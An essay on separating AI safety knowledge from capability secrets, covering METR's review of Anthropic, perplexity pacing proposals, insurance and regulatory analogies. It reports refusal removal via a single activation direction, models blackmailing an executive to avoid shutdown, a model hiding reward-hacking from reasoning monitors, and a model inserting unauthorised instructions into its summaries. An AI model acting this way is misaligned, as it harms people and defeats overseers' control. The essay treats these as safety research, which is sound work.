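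## Can AI safety knowledge be separated from the know-how that makes models capable?

Laws that let AI companies redact trade secrets are based on the assumption that a company can remove the secret and still disclose something useful. The fictional company Larkfield could do this because the only part of its recipe in its sentence was a percentage. Other AI safety knowledge consists largely of capability know-how, meaning knowledge of data, training methods and engineering that would help a competitor build a more capable model.

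### Eight kinds of safety knowledge

The table sorts AI safety knowledge by who could exploit it. It lists competitors separately from misusers (people who want to cause harm with a model) because a detail may be useful to only one of the two groups. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Kind of knowledge | What a competitor gains | What a misuser gains | What stays useful without the technical detail |
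|---|---|---|---|
| Incident facts | Little | Little, once the company has fixed the weakness | Most of it |
| Evaluation results | A preview of the next product, if the model is unreleased | An idea of which model to try | Most of it |
| Evaluation methods | Some, since a good test can also guide training | Ways to draw out a dangerous ability | What to test for, but not how |
| Misuse indicators, such as suspicious account patterns | Little | How to avoid getting caught | Almost nothing |
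| Safeguard designs, such as filters and monitors | Saved effort | Clues to getting round them | The general idea, and whether it worked |
| Alignment training methods, which teach a model to behave as intended | Often a better product | Sometimes a way to undo the training | Only the news that something worked |
| Interpretability findings, about what happens inside a model | Sometimes a better way to train | Ways to disable refusals in models they can download | Often the main finding |
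| Measures of research speed | Where a rival stands, and which research paid off | Almost nothing | An overall rate that outsiders cannot check |

Misuse indicators have to include network addresses and prompt patterns, because without them no warning remains. If a company publishes these details, abusers change their habits. But sharing them with a rival does the company very little harm, so it can limit who sees them instead of removing them. The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange suits misuse indicators well.

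Interpretability findings that reveal nothing about training can still help people misuse models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 chat models that anyone can download. It found that each model's refusals depended on one pattern of internal activity, and that erasing the pattern largely stopped the model from refusing. The result that showed developers how shallow their safety training was also gave misusers a way to undo it.

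*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a similar scheme to help the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, decide what to share with their counterparts abroad. The institutes would share testing standards, testing software and definitions of an incident by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, because these may show how to bring out a dangerous ability. The most sensitive group includes detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies and test results for unreleased models.

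Once a company releases the model, the same results move into Thurnherr's middle group. Waiting until then therefore removes much of the commercial objection, but it also delays the warning. Some of the objection remains, since Thurnherr also warns that leaked results could draw a hostile group to research it would not otherwise have considered promising.

### The argument that they are entangled

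Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety work that became capability know-how. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the first model to earn high scores from the second. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 for goals that are hard to write as a formula. In one test, they used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

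In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. The method for making AI do what people want had also made it more appealing to customers.

This is likely to happen again, because a model that misunderstands instructions is both less safe and less useful. For example, researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise a model whose work is too hard for people to check unaided. If they succeed, the company can catch more bad behaviour, but it can also score the model's work more accurately during training, which should make the model better at hard tasks.

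Richard Ren and colleagues found a related problem in how researchers measure safety. For *Safetywashing* (2024), they collected dozens of models' results on standard capability tests and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to a single capability score. That score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between models. They then calculated how strongly results on each safety test correlated with it. The correlation was around 0.8 for a test of moral judgement and for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by training a bigger model.

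Not every test followed this pattern. Tests of bias had a much weaker link to capability, and more capable models did worse on a test that penalizes knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and other colleagues followed up with *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy. They first asked a model neutral questions to establish what it believed, then pressed it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Better tests can therefore separate at least one part of safety from capability.

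The 2024 result is also more of a problem for measuring safety than for sharing information about it. A rival learns nothing it can copy from a truthfulness score, even if the score rose only because the model got bigger. The history of human feedback is stronger evidence that safety knowledge is hard to separate from capability know-how, because the safety method was itself the valuable secret.

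### Findings that were useful without the recipe

Other developers have been able to use several recent findings without learning how anyone trained a model. In June 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model handled email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Anthropic ran the test on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic could find this behaviour in rivals' models because the test required only access to them. It also released the code so that others could repeat the test.

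OpenAI had published another such finding in March 2025. It read the reasoning that a model wrote out before acting and caught the model cheating on programming tasks. When OpenAI penalised the model for thinking about cheating, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Other developers can follow the practical advice, which is to avoid scoring a model's reasoning, without knowing anything about OpenAI's tasks or data.

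The same is true of some of the 2026 incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had inserted unauthorised instructions into its own summaries, any rival could search its own models' summaries for such instructions.

These findings could spread because each recipient had its own model to examine and only needed to know what to look for. Fixes are harder to share, because explaining one fully may mean describing the company's training, as it would for those summaries. Companies also chose which findings to publish, presumably ones that revealed little, so these cases don't show how much of their unpublished work they could share as easily.

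### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The speed of a company's research is a safety signal because AI that helps build its successor could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has learned to oversee them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it both sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

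METR spent eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, investigating Anthropic's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. The staff also saw measures of each training stage, the computing power each stage took, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

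Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, but reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

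Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's explanation for the redactions, that the evidence could speed up other developers, is credible for this material. A rival who knew which improvements had worked, and what Anthropic expected to slow it down next, could plan its own research better. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

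The explanation is much less convincing for an earlier omission. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

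Knowing that the figure was 1.97 would not help anyone train a better model, but the difference between "not yet two" and "roughly two" matters a great deal when the policy's threshold is two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

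A company can also keep evidence private without redacting it, by publishing only a summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic had no specific redactions it wanted METR to comment on, but the report only summarized much of its evidence, such as a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Outsiders can still do something with a single overall figure. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, used it to estimate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves:

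1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of the algorithms. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. To double overall progress, the algorithms would therefore have to improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the output then requires four to nine times the labour.
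3. Easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much in total.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had guessed a figure of about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The weak point in Cotra's estimate is the second step's assumption about how much labour and experiments each contribute to the result. If labour accounted for only a third and experiments for two-thirds, the same output would need 8 to 27 times the labour. Some of the redacted detail about bottlenecks might show which assumption is more accurate.

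Readers also cannot check METR's estimate that AI caused roughly 80% of the current acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. They have to trust METR, which disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full version. Legislators who kept it secret could read it without exposing it to competitors.

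Some measures of research speed reveal less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, and the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measures. The division of computing power most needs an outside check, because METR had planned to examine how Anthropic split it between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

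### The perplexity figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures of a kind that AI companies had usually kept private. The figures concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower figure means better predictions.

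OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a collection of its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) adds that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to choosing between about 2.1.

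In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

Competitors did learn about OpenAI's progress in pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 on. A rival could use that information when deciding how to divide its computing power between pretraining and later training, but it would not learn what OpenAI had changed. The figures are also uncertain, since OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of unseen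 text to test on.

Twelve days later, Anthropic responded with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called OpenAI's article a valuable contribution and offered to work on shared measures. The curve goes back to the first Claude model in 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), it also revealed three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last well ahead of anything Anthropic had released.

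Kaplan argued that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples, with Anthropic's AECI as the measure of capability:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

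GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but scored well below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He also warned that a company could shift its measured loss by changing how it trains or tests. Each company runs its own test, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not the loss values themselves.

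Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set, but they are more worried about cheating. Their example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still never reach the limit, because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, which makes its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but auditors would have to read a company's training algorithms and data to catch subtler ones. So although a company can publish its loss without revealing its recipe, it would have to show auditors the recipe for them to verify that loss.

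A limit could also make the secrets more valuable. Larsen and colleagues expect companies to keep finding better algorithms that they are not yet allowed to use. If someone leaked or stole those algorithms, another developer could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think even an incomplete limit would slow development, and developers could improve the limit later.

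Anthropic's decision to publish also suggests that how sensitive such figures are depends partly on what rivals have disclosed. A company that publishes alone shows competitors its position and learns nothing about theirs. Once OpenAI had published, Anthropic had less reason not to. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz suspected that the redacted part of METR's assessment contained Anthropic's perplexity scores. If that guess was right, Anthropic published, within a month, figures it had treated as too sensitive to release.

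At about the same time, according to 机器之心, McCandlish also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken less than 10^26 computing operations to train, and many far less. That suggests to rivals how efficient Anthropic's methods are. It also matters to lawmakers, because 10^26 operations is the threshold in California's law. Some very capable models may fall below it, although the law also counts later rounds of training. Legislatures need this kind of information to set a sensible threshold.

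### Where other industries drew the line

Airlines can pool data about unstable approaches, such as a plane coming in too fast, because the data doesn't reveal their fares or routes. Similarly, AI companies usually wouldn't reveal trade secrets by sharing facts about incidents or test results for models already on sale, which a rival could often get by running the tests itself. Like the patient outcomes that drug makers must report, both describe what the product did and not how the company made it.

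Safeguard designs are partly like the protective measures on a chemical's data sheet. A worker can wear the right gloves without knowing the formula, and a rival can copy Larkfield's separate log without knowing how Larkfield trains its agents. Unlike gloves, though, a filter may become less effective when people learn how it works, because they may find a way past it. Companies can publish the general design and keep the settings private. They also need to withhold the details of evaluation methods that show how to bring out a dangerous ability.

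Alignment training methods are more like the name of a secret solvent, because the information that is useful for safety is also the information that is commercially valuable. Drug regulators can usually keep manufacturing methods confidential because most side effects come from the drug itself rather than from manufacturing mistakes. An AI model's faults often come from its training, which is the equivalent of manufacturing. Other developers can look for a fault once they know about it, but its cause and its fix may both be part of the training method that the original developer wants to keep secret.

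Measures of research speed have no close equivalent in the older industries. Aviation regulators never needed to know how quickly companies were getting better at inventing aircraft. In AI, the pace of invention may itself be a danger, and companies compete on it more than on anything else. They can publish an overall rate without revealing much, but the evidence behind it will often be the information a rival wants.

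## Which conditions behind the older arrangements does AI meet?

Even when an AI company could describe a danger without giving away its methods, it needs a reason to do so and some protection if it does. The older arrangements relied on six conditions, in different combinations:

1. One company's accident hurts the others.
2. Companies do not compete on what they share.
3. An insurer or lender rewards good safety.
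4. A trusted third party can hold the information.
5. The law protects what companies share.
6. A regulator can compel what they do not volunteer.

The entries in the table are judgements. The insurance column covers only whether insurers or lenders helped to make the arrangement work.

| | Shared damage | Little rivalry over the facts | Insurance | Third party | Legal protection | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
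| Airlines | Partly | Yes | No clear role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear operators | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offshore drillers | Partly | Partly | No clear role | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Chemical makers | Partly | Not for formulas | No clear role | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Drug and device makers | Little | Partly | No clear role | No | Partly | Yes |
| Car makers | Little | Partly | No clear role | No | Partly | Yes |
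| AI developers | Partly | For incidents and attacks | Very little | By invitation | Partly | In some places |

An arrangement can work without meeting all six conditions. The FDA can publish reports of harm mainly because it can order companies to submit them. Peer evaluation of nuclear plants needed many more of the conditions, including operators who feared accidents at one another's plants and an insurer that read the results.

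### Do AI companies have a reason to share?

An AI accident can cause political trouble for the whole industry. On September 22, 2026, Stan reports, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, which would affect every leading developer. But the direct consequences of an incident have fallen mostly on the company responsible. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, while its competitors went on releasing models. Unlike a nuclear utility, which could lose its reactors because of another operator's accident, an AI company might gain customers from a competitor's.

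Fear of a shared backlash also does not fully explain why Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a joint standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the talks started before the public alarm of September. A July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prompted them.

AI companies can share jailbreaks and basic facts about incidents without helping a rival much, but they compete directly on training methods. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a study by Ding that suggests why knowledge about training is so hard to share even when both sides want to. Ding examined American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more closely the two sides had to work together and the more they had to trust each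 other, because each risked exposing sensitive information. Helping a rival to correct a model's training could likewise take weeks of joint work on both companies' methods.

Insurers have so far given AI developers little reward for safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning that an ordinary cyber or liability policy may pay for damage an agent causes, although the insurer did not consider that risk when setting the price. The insurer therefore cannot charge a careful company less. Some insurers have started to exclude AI losses instead, which does not reward careful companies either. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for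 governing autonomous agents.

The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and many co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they would gain from a larger market. Their description of the current market is still credible, since it makes insurers look unprepared.

Better insurance policies for businesses that use agents would not necessarily put pressure on the companies that train the underlying models. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure of those models.

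### Who could hold the information, and who could demand it?

METR has shown that an outside body can read an AI company's secrets and publish useful conclusions. But METR depends on invitations and does not routinely pool companies' data as MITRE does for airlines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that evaluators get access at a company's discretion, under a nondisclosure agreement, one release at a time. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Airlines' landing data is of little interest to spies, so an AI version of MITRE would need far better security.

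Legal protection depends on where the information goes. California exempts incident reports from its public records law but does not keep them out of court. Companies may also tell a government agency more than the law requires. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a developer briefs officials on a new ability or early results from its own tests. Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act would probably protect such a confidential briefing from public release, but AI companies lack the stronger federal protection given to information that airlines volunteer to the FAA.

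California and the EU can compel some reports, but few about near misses. The United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI, and the companies disagree about what kind it should have. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency like the FAA that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body that the government oversees and that companies join voluntarily at first.

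The law professor Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes a commission of perhaps five members and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. He would prefer it to be independent, but recent Supreme Court decisions make him doubt that Congress still has the power to make it so. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setters and auditors instead of a regulator that the White House controls. White House control also affects trade secrets, because a company may hesitate to give its unreleased models to an agency whose leaders a president can replace at will. But auditors cannot compel anything unless a law gives them that power.

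### Eight lessons from airlines and nuclear power

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more optimistic in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, the most direct attempt to apply these precedents to AI. They argue that voluntary programmes can use AI companies' own expertise to reduce risks without burdening the companies too much. They draw eight lessons from voluntary safety programmes, four from aviation and four from nuclear power, and turn them into five recommendations for industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators.

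Their sources include regulators' documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. These are strong evidence of how the programmes work. They also show that pooled aviation data can reveal a hazard no single airline would have recognised, such as the false ground warnings in northern California, and that nuclear power operators will criticise one another harshly in private.

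The evidence is weaker for Simpson and colleagues' broader claim that industry groups were key to making both industries safer. Both became safer, but nobody has separated the groups' contribution from other causes, such as regulation and better equipment.

They also chose two of the most successful cases. Offshore drilling and chemicals make voluntary programmes look less promising. Cox stayed outside the Center for Offshore Safety, and members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, polluted more than similar companies. AI resembles those industries in at least one way, since several important developers have not joined the Forum.

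### Proposals for new AI bodies

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body that would test the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It would look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money.

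Because this body would test only finished models, it would not need the most valuable secrets. It would still see unreleased products, and Hassabis does not explain how it would keep what it learned from reaching competitors. It would at least need a permanent staff. INPO borrows engineers from other utilities, but an engineer on loan from Google would return there knowing what she had seen at OpenAI.

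Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokerage firms and is itself supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would follow the same model but without government supervision, which is an important part of it.

The Council on Foreign Relations compares evaluators paid by AI companies to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that only funders outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" means. Companies could pay for testing tools that all evaluators would share. This division is sensible because a company gains more from a weak standard than from a faulty tool that its rivals also use.

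*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes closer supervision. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner who saw a model's training could trace a fault to its cause, which someone testing only the finished model often can't do. The examiners would know more secrets than anyone else outside the company, so they would need a strict duty of confidentiality and probably a ban on moving straight to a competitor. Taxpayers could pay for the examiners, or the government could charge the developers.

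Several proposals would pool information about incidents. An October 2025 article in Gizmodo suggested that AI companies should have their own version of CAST, because they seemed to be working on safety individually. The article overlooked the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members had signed that March, but AI did lack a joint group that chose safety measures for the whole industry.

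Trout and colleagues suggest two databases. Insurers would build the first from public reports and their policyholders' private data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would run the second and accept voluntary, anonymised reports, as NASA does from pilots. NIST is a good choice because, like NASA, it does not regulate those who report to it.

Both databases would draw largely on businesses that use AI agents, which makes secrecy easier to manage. Unlike a frontier developer, a bank whose agent made unauthorised payments would be hard to identify from an anonymised report. The bank also would not know how the developer trained the model, so it could not reveal this, but its report might not explain why the agent failed.

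An independent investigator could find out. Hatz's review includes work that uses accident investigations in aviation and nuclear power as models for AI. Such a body might handle trade secrets as the US Chemical Safety Board does, which publishes the causes of an accident but can withhold commercial details. Taxpayers fund the Board and should probably fund an AI investigator too, so that it does not depend on the companies it investigates. The investigator should also be free to choose its own questions, unlike METR, which agreed its questions with OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry.

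Trout and colleagues propose a private alternative, in which insurers would require a detailed technical report before settling a major claim. The policyholder's premiums would help pay for the investigation. Other companies would learn from it only if the insurer shared the findings.

Insurers could also inspect AI systems before anything goes wrong. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI agents and use the results to set prices. An insurer can measure how often an agent fails without asking for anyone's training methods. Policyholders would pay for the testing through their premiums.

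One proposal for the worst disasters is that frontier AI developers could jointly own an insurer, with the government covering losses beyond what it could pay. Nuclear utilities already own such an insurer for damage to their plants. Each AI company would then have to help pay for another's disaster, a condition that AI now meets only in part. The companies would therefore want to know how careful the others were, and they could let a third party inspect them all and report only the results. The government's guarantee would need limits to avoid weakening this incentive.

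### Are the comparisons sound?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of such comparisons often say that AI is mostly software, develops much faster, and belongs to private companies, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ greatly. Finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That is a good reason to study INPO, but it does not show that an AI version would work.

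In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concludes that none is a perfect match and that the best model depends on how AI develops. Nuclear rules may suit AI if dangerous systems need a lot of resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, but the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide if dangerous systems are easy to obtain. By late 2026 AI fitted both descriptions, because the strongest models needed enormous data centres while anyone could download others that were only some months behind.

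**AI lacks settled categories of failure.** Pilots and regulators know what an unstable approach is, but AI researchers still disagree about what to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses aviation and clinical research as models but acknowledges that what to measure is more contested for AI than for a drug trial or an aircraft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports a lack of stable scientific consensus and finds that new AI safety practices often conflict with established risk management.

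This makes it hard to compare AI companies' failure rates the way ASIAS compares airlines'. It is a weaker objection to sharing accounts of individual incidents, since pilots had been reporting close calls for decades before the NTSB asked the FAA to define the term objectively. AI developers could begin with a rough list of events to report. Ortega, one author in Hatz's review, recommends that they decide in advance which events to report.

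**AI models can change within months.** PSA Airlines waited three to six months for its data to appear in ASIAS. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a benchmark that slow might describe models that companies had already replaced. A certificate would also describe an old version if the developer changed the model after the test. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter, and a database could send out urgent warnings within days. Some lessons will still apply after a model is replaced, such as keeping an activity log where the agent can't change it.

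No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Once a developer lets people download its model, it cannot take the model back. Hassabis would apply his tests to any frontier model deployed in the United States, including foreign and open ones, but this would not stop people elsewhere from using a model that failed.

Supporters of the nuclear comparison answer that only a few companies matter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules can focus on 5 to 10 of the biggest. Many steps in the AI supply chain, which includes advanced chips, have only one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This is a strong argument that governments could limit who trains the largest models, but a weaker one that developers would share safety information,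 because export controls on chips would not make a Chinese developer report its near misses and might make it less willing to. Published warnings would at least reach developers outside the arrangement.

**Deliberate misuse.** Airlines can share the details of a near miss widely because hardly anyone wants to cause one. Reports of how someone misused an AI model need a private channel, such as the Forum's, because other people could copy the method.

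But companies may not be able to keep their secrets for long. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He expects key ideas about powerful AI to leak in the same way, leaving the leading developer little time to work on safety before its rivals catch up.

A standards body that the three leading companies design could shut out newcomers by requiring tests that only those companies can afford, or by certifying only the auditors they already use. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source developers seats on the board. These protections are useful, but a startup would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

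The same problem arises between countries. The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, conclude that the plan looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, and warn that rivals will not consider an AI plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is outside the Forum, called Hassabis's proposal "a thoughtful framework overall", according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that some outsiders might join a body if they thought its rules were fair. They would have more reason to think so if they helped write the tests and if people who worked for none of the companies decided who passed.
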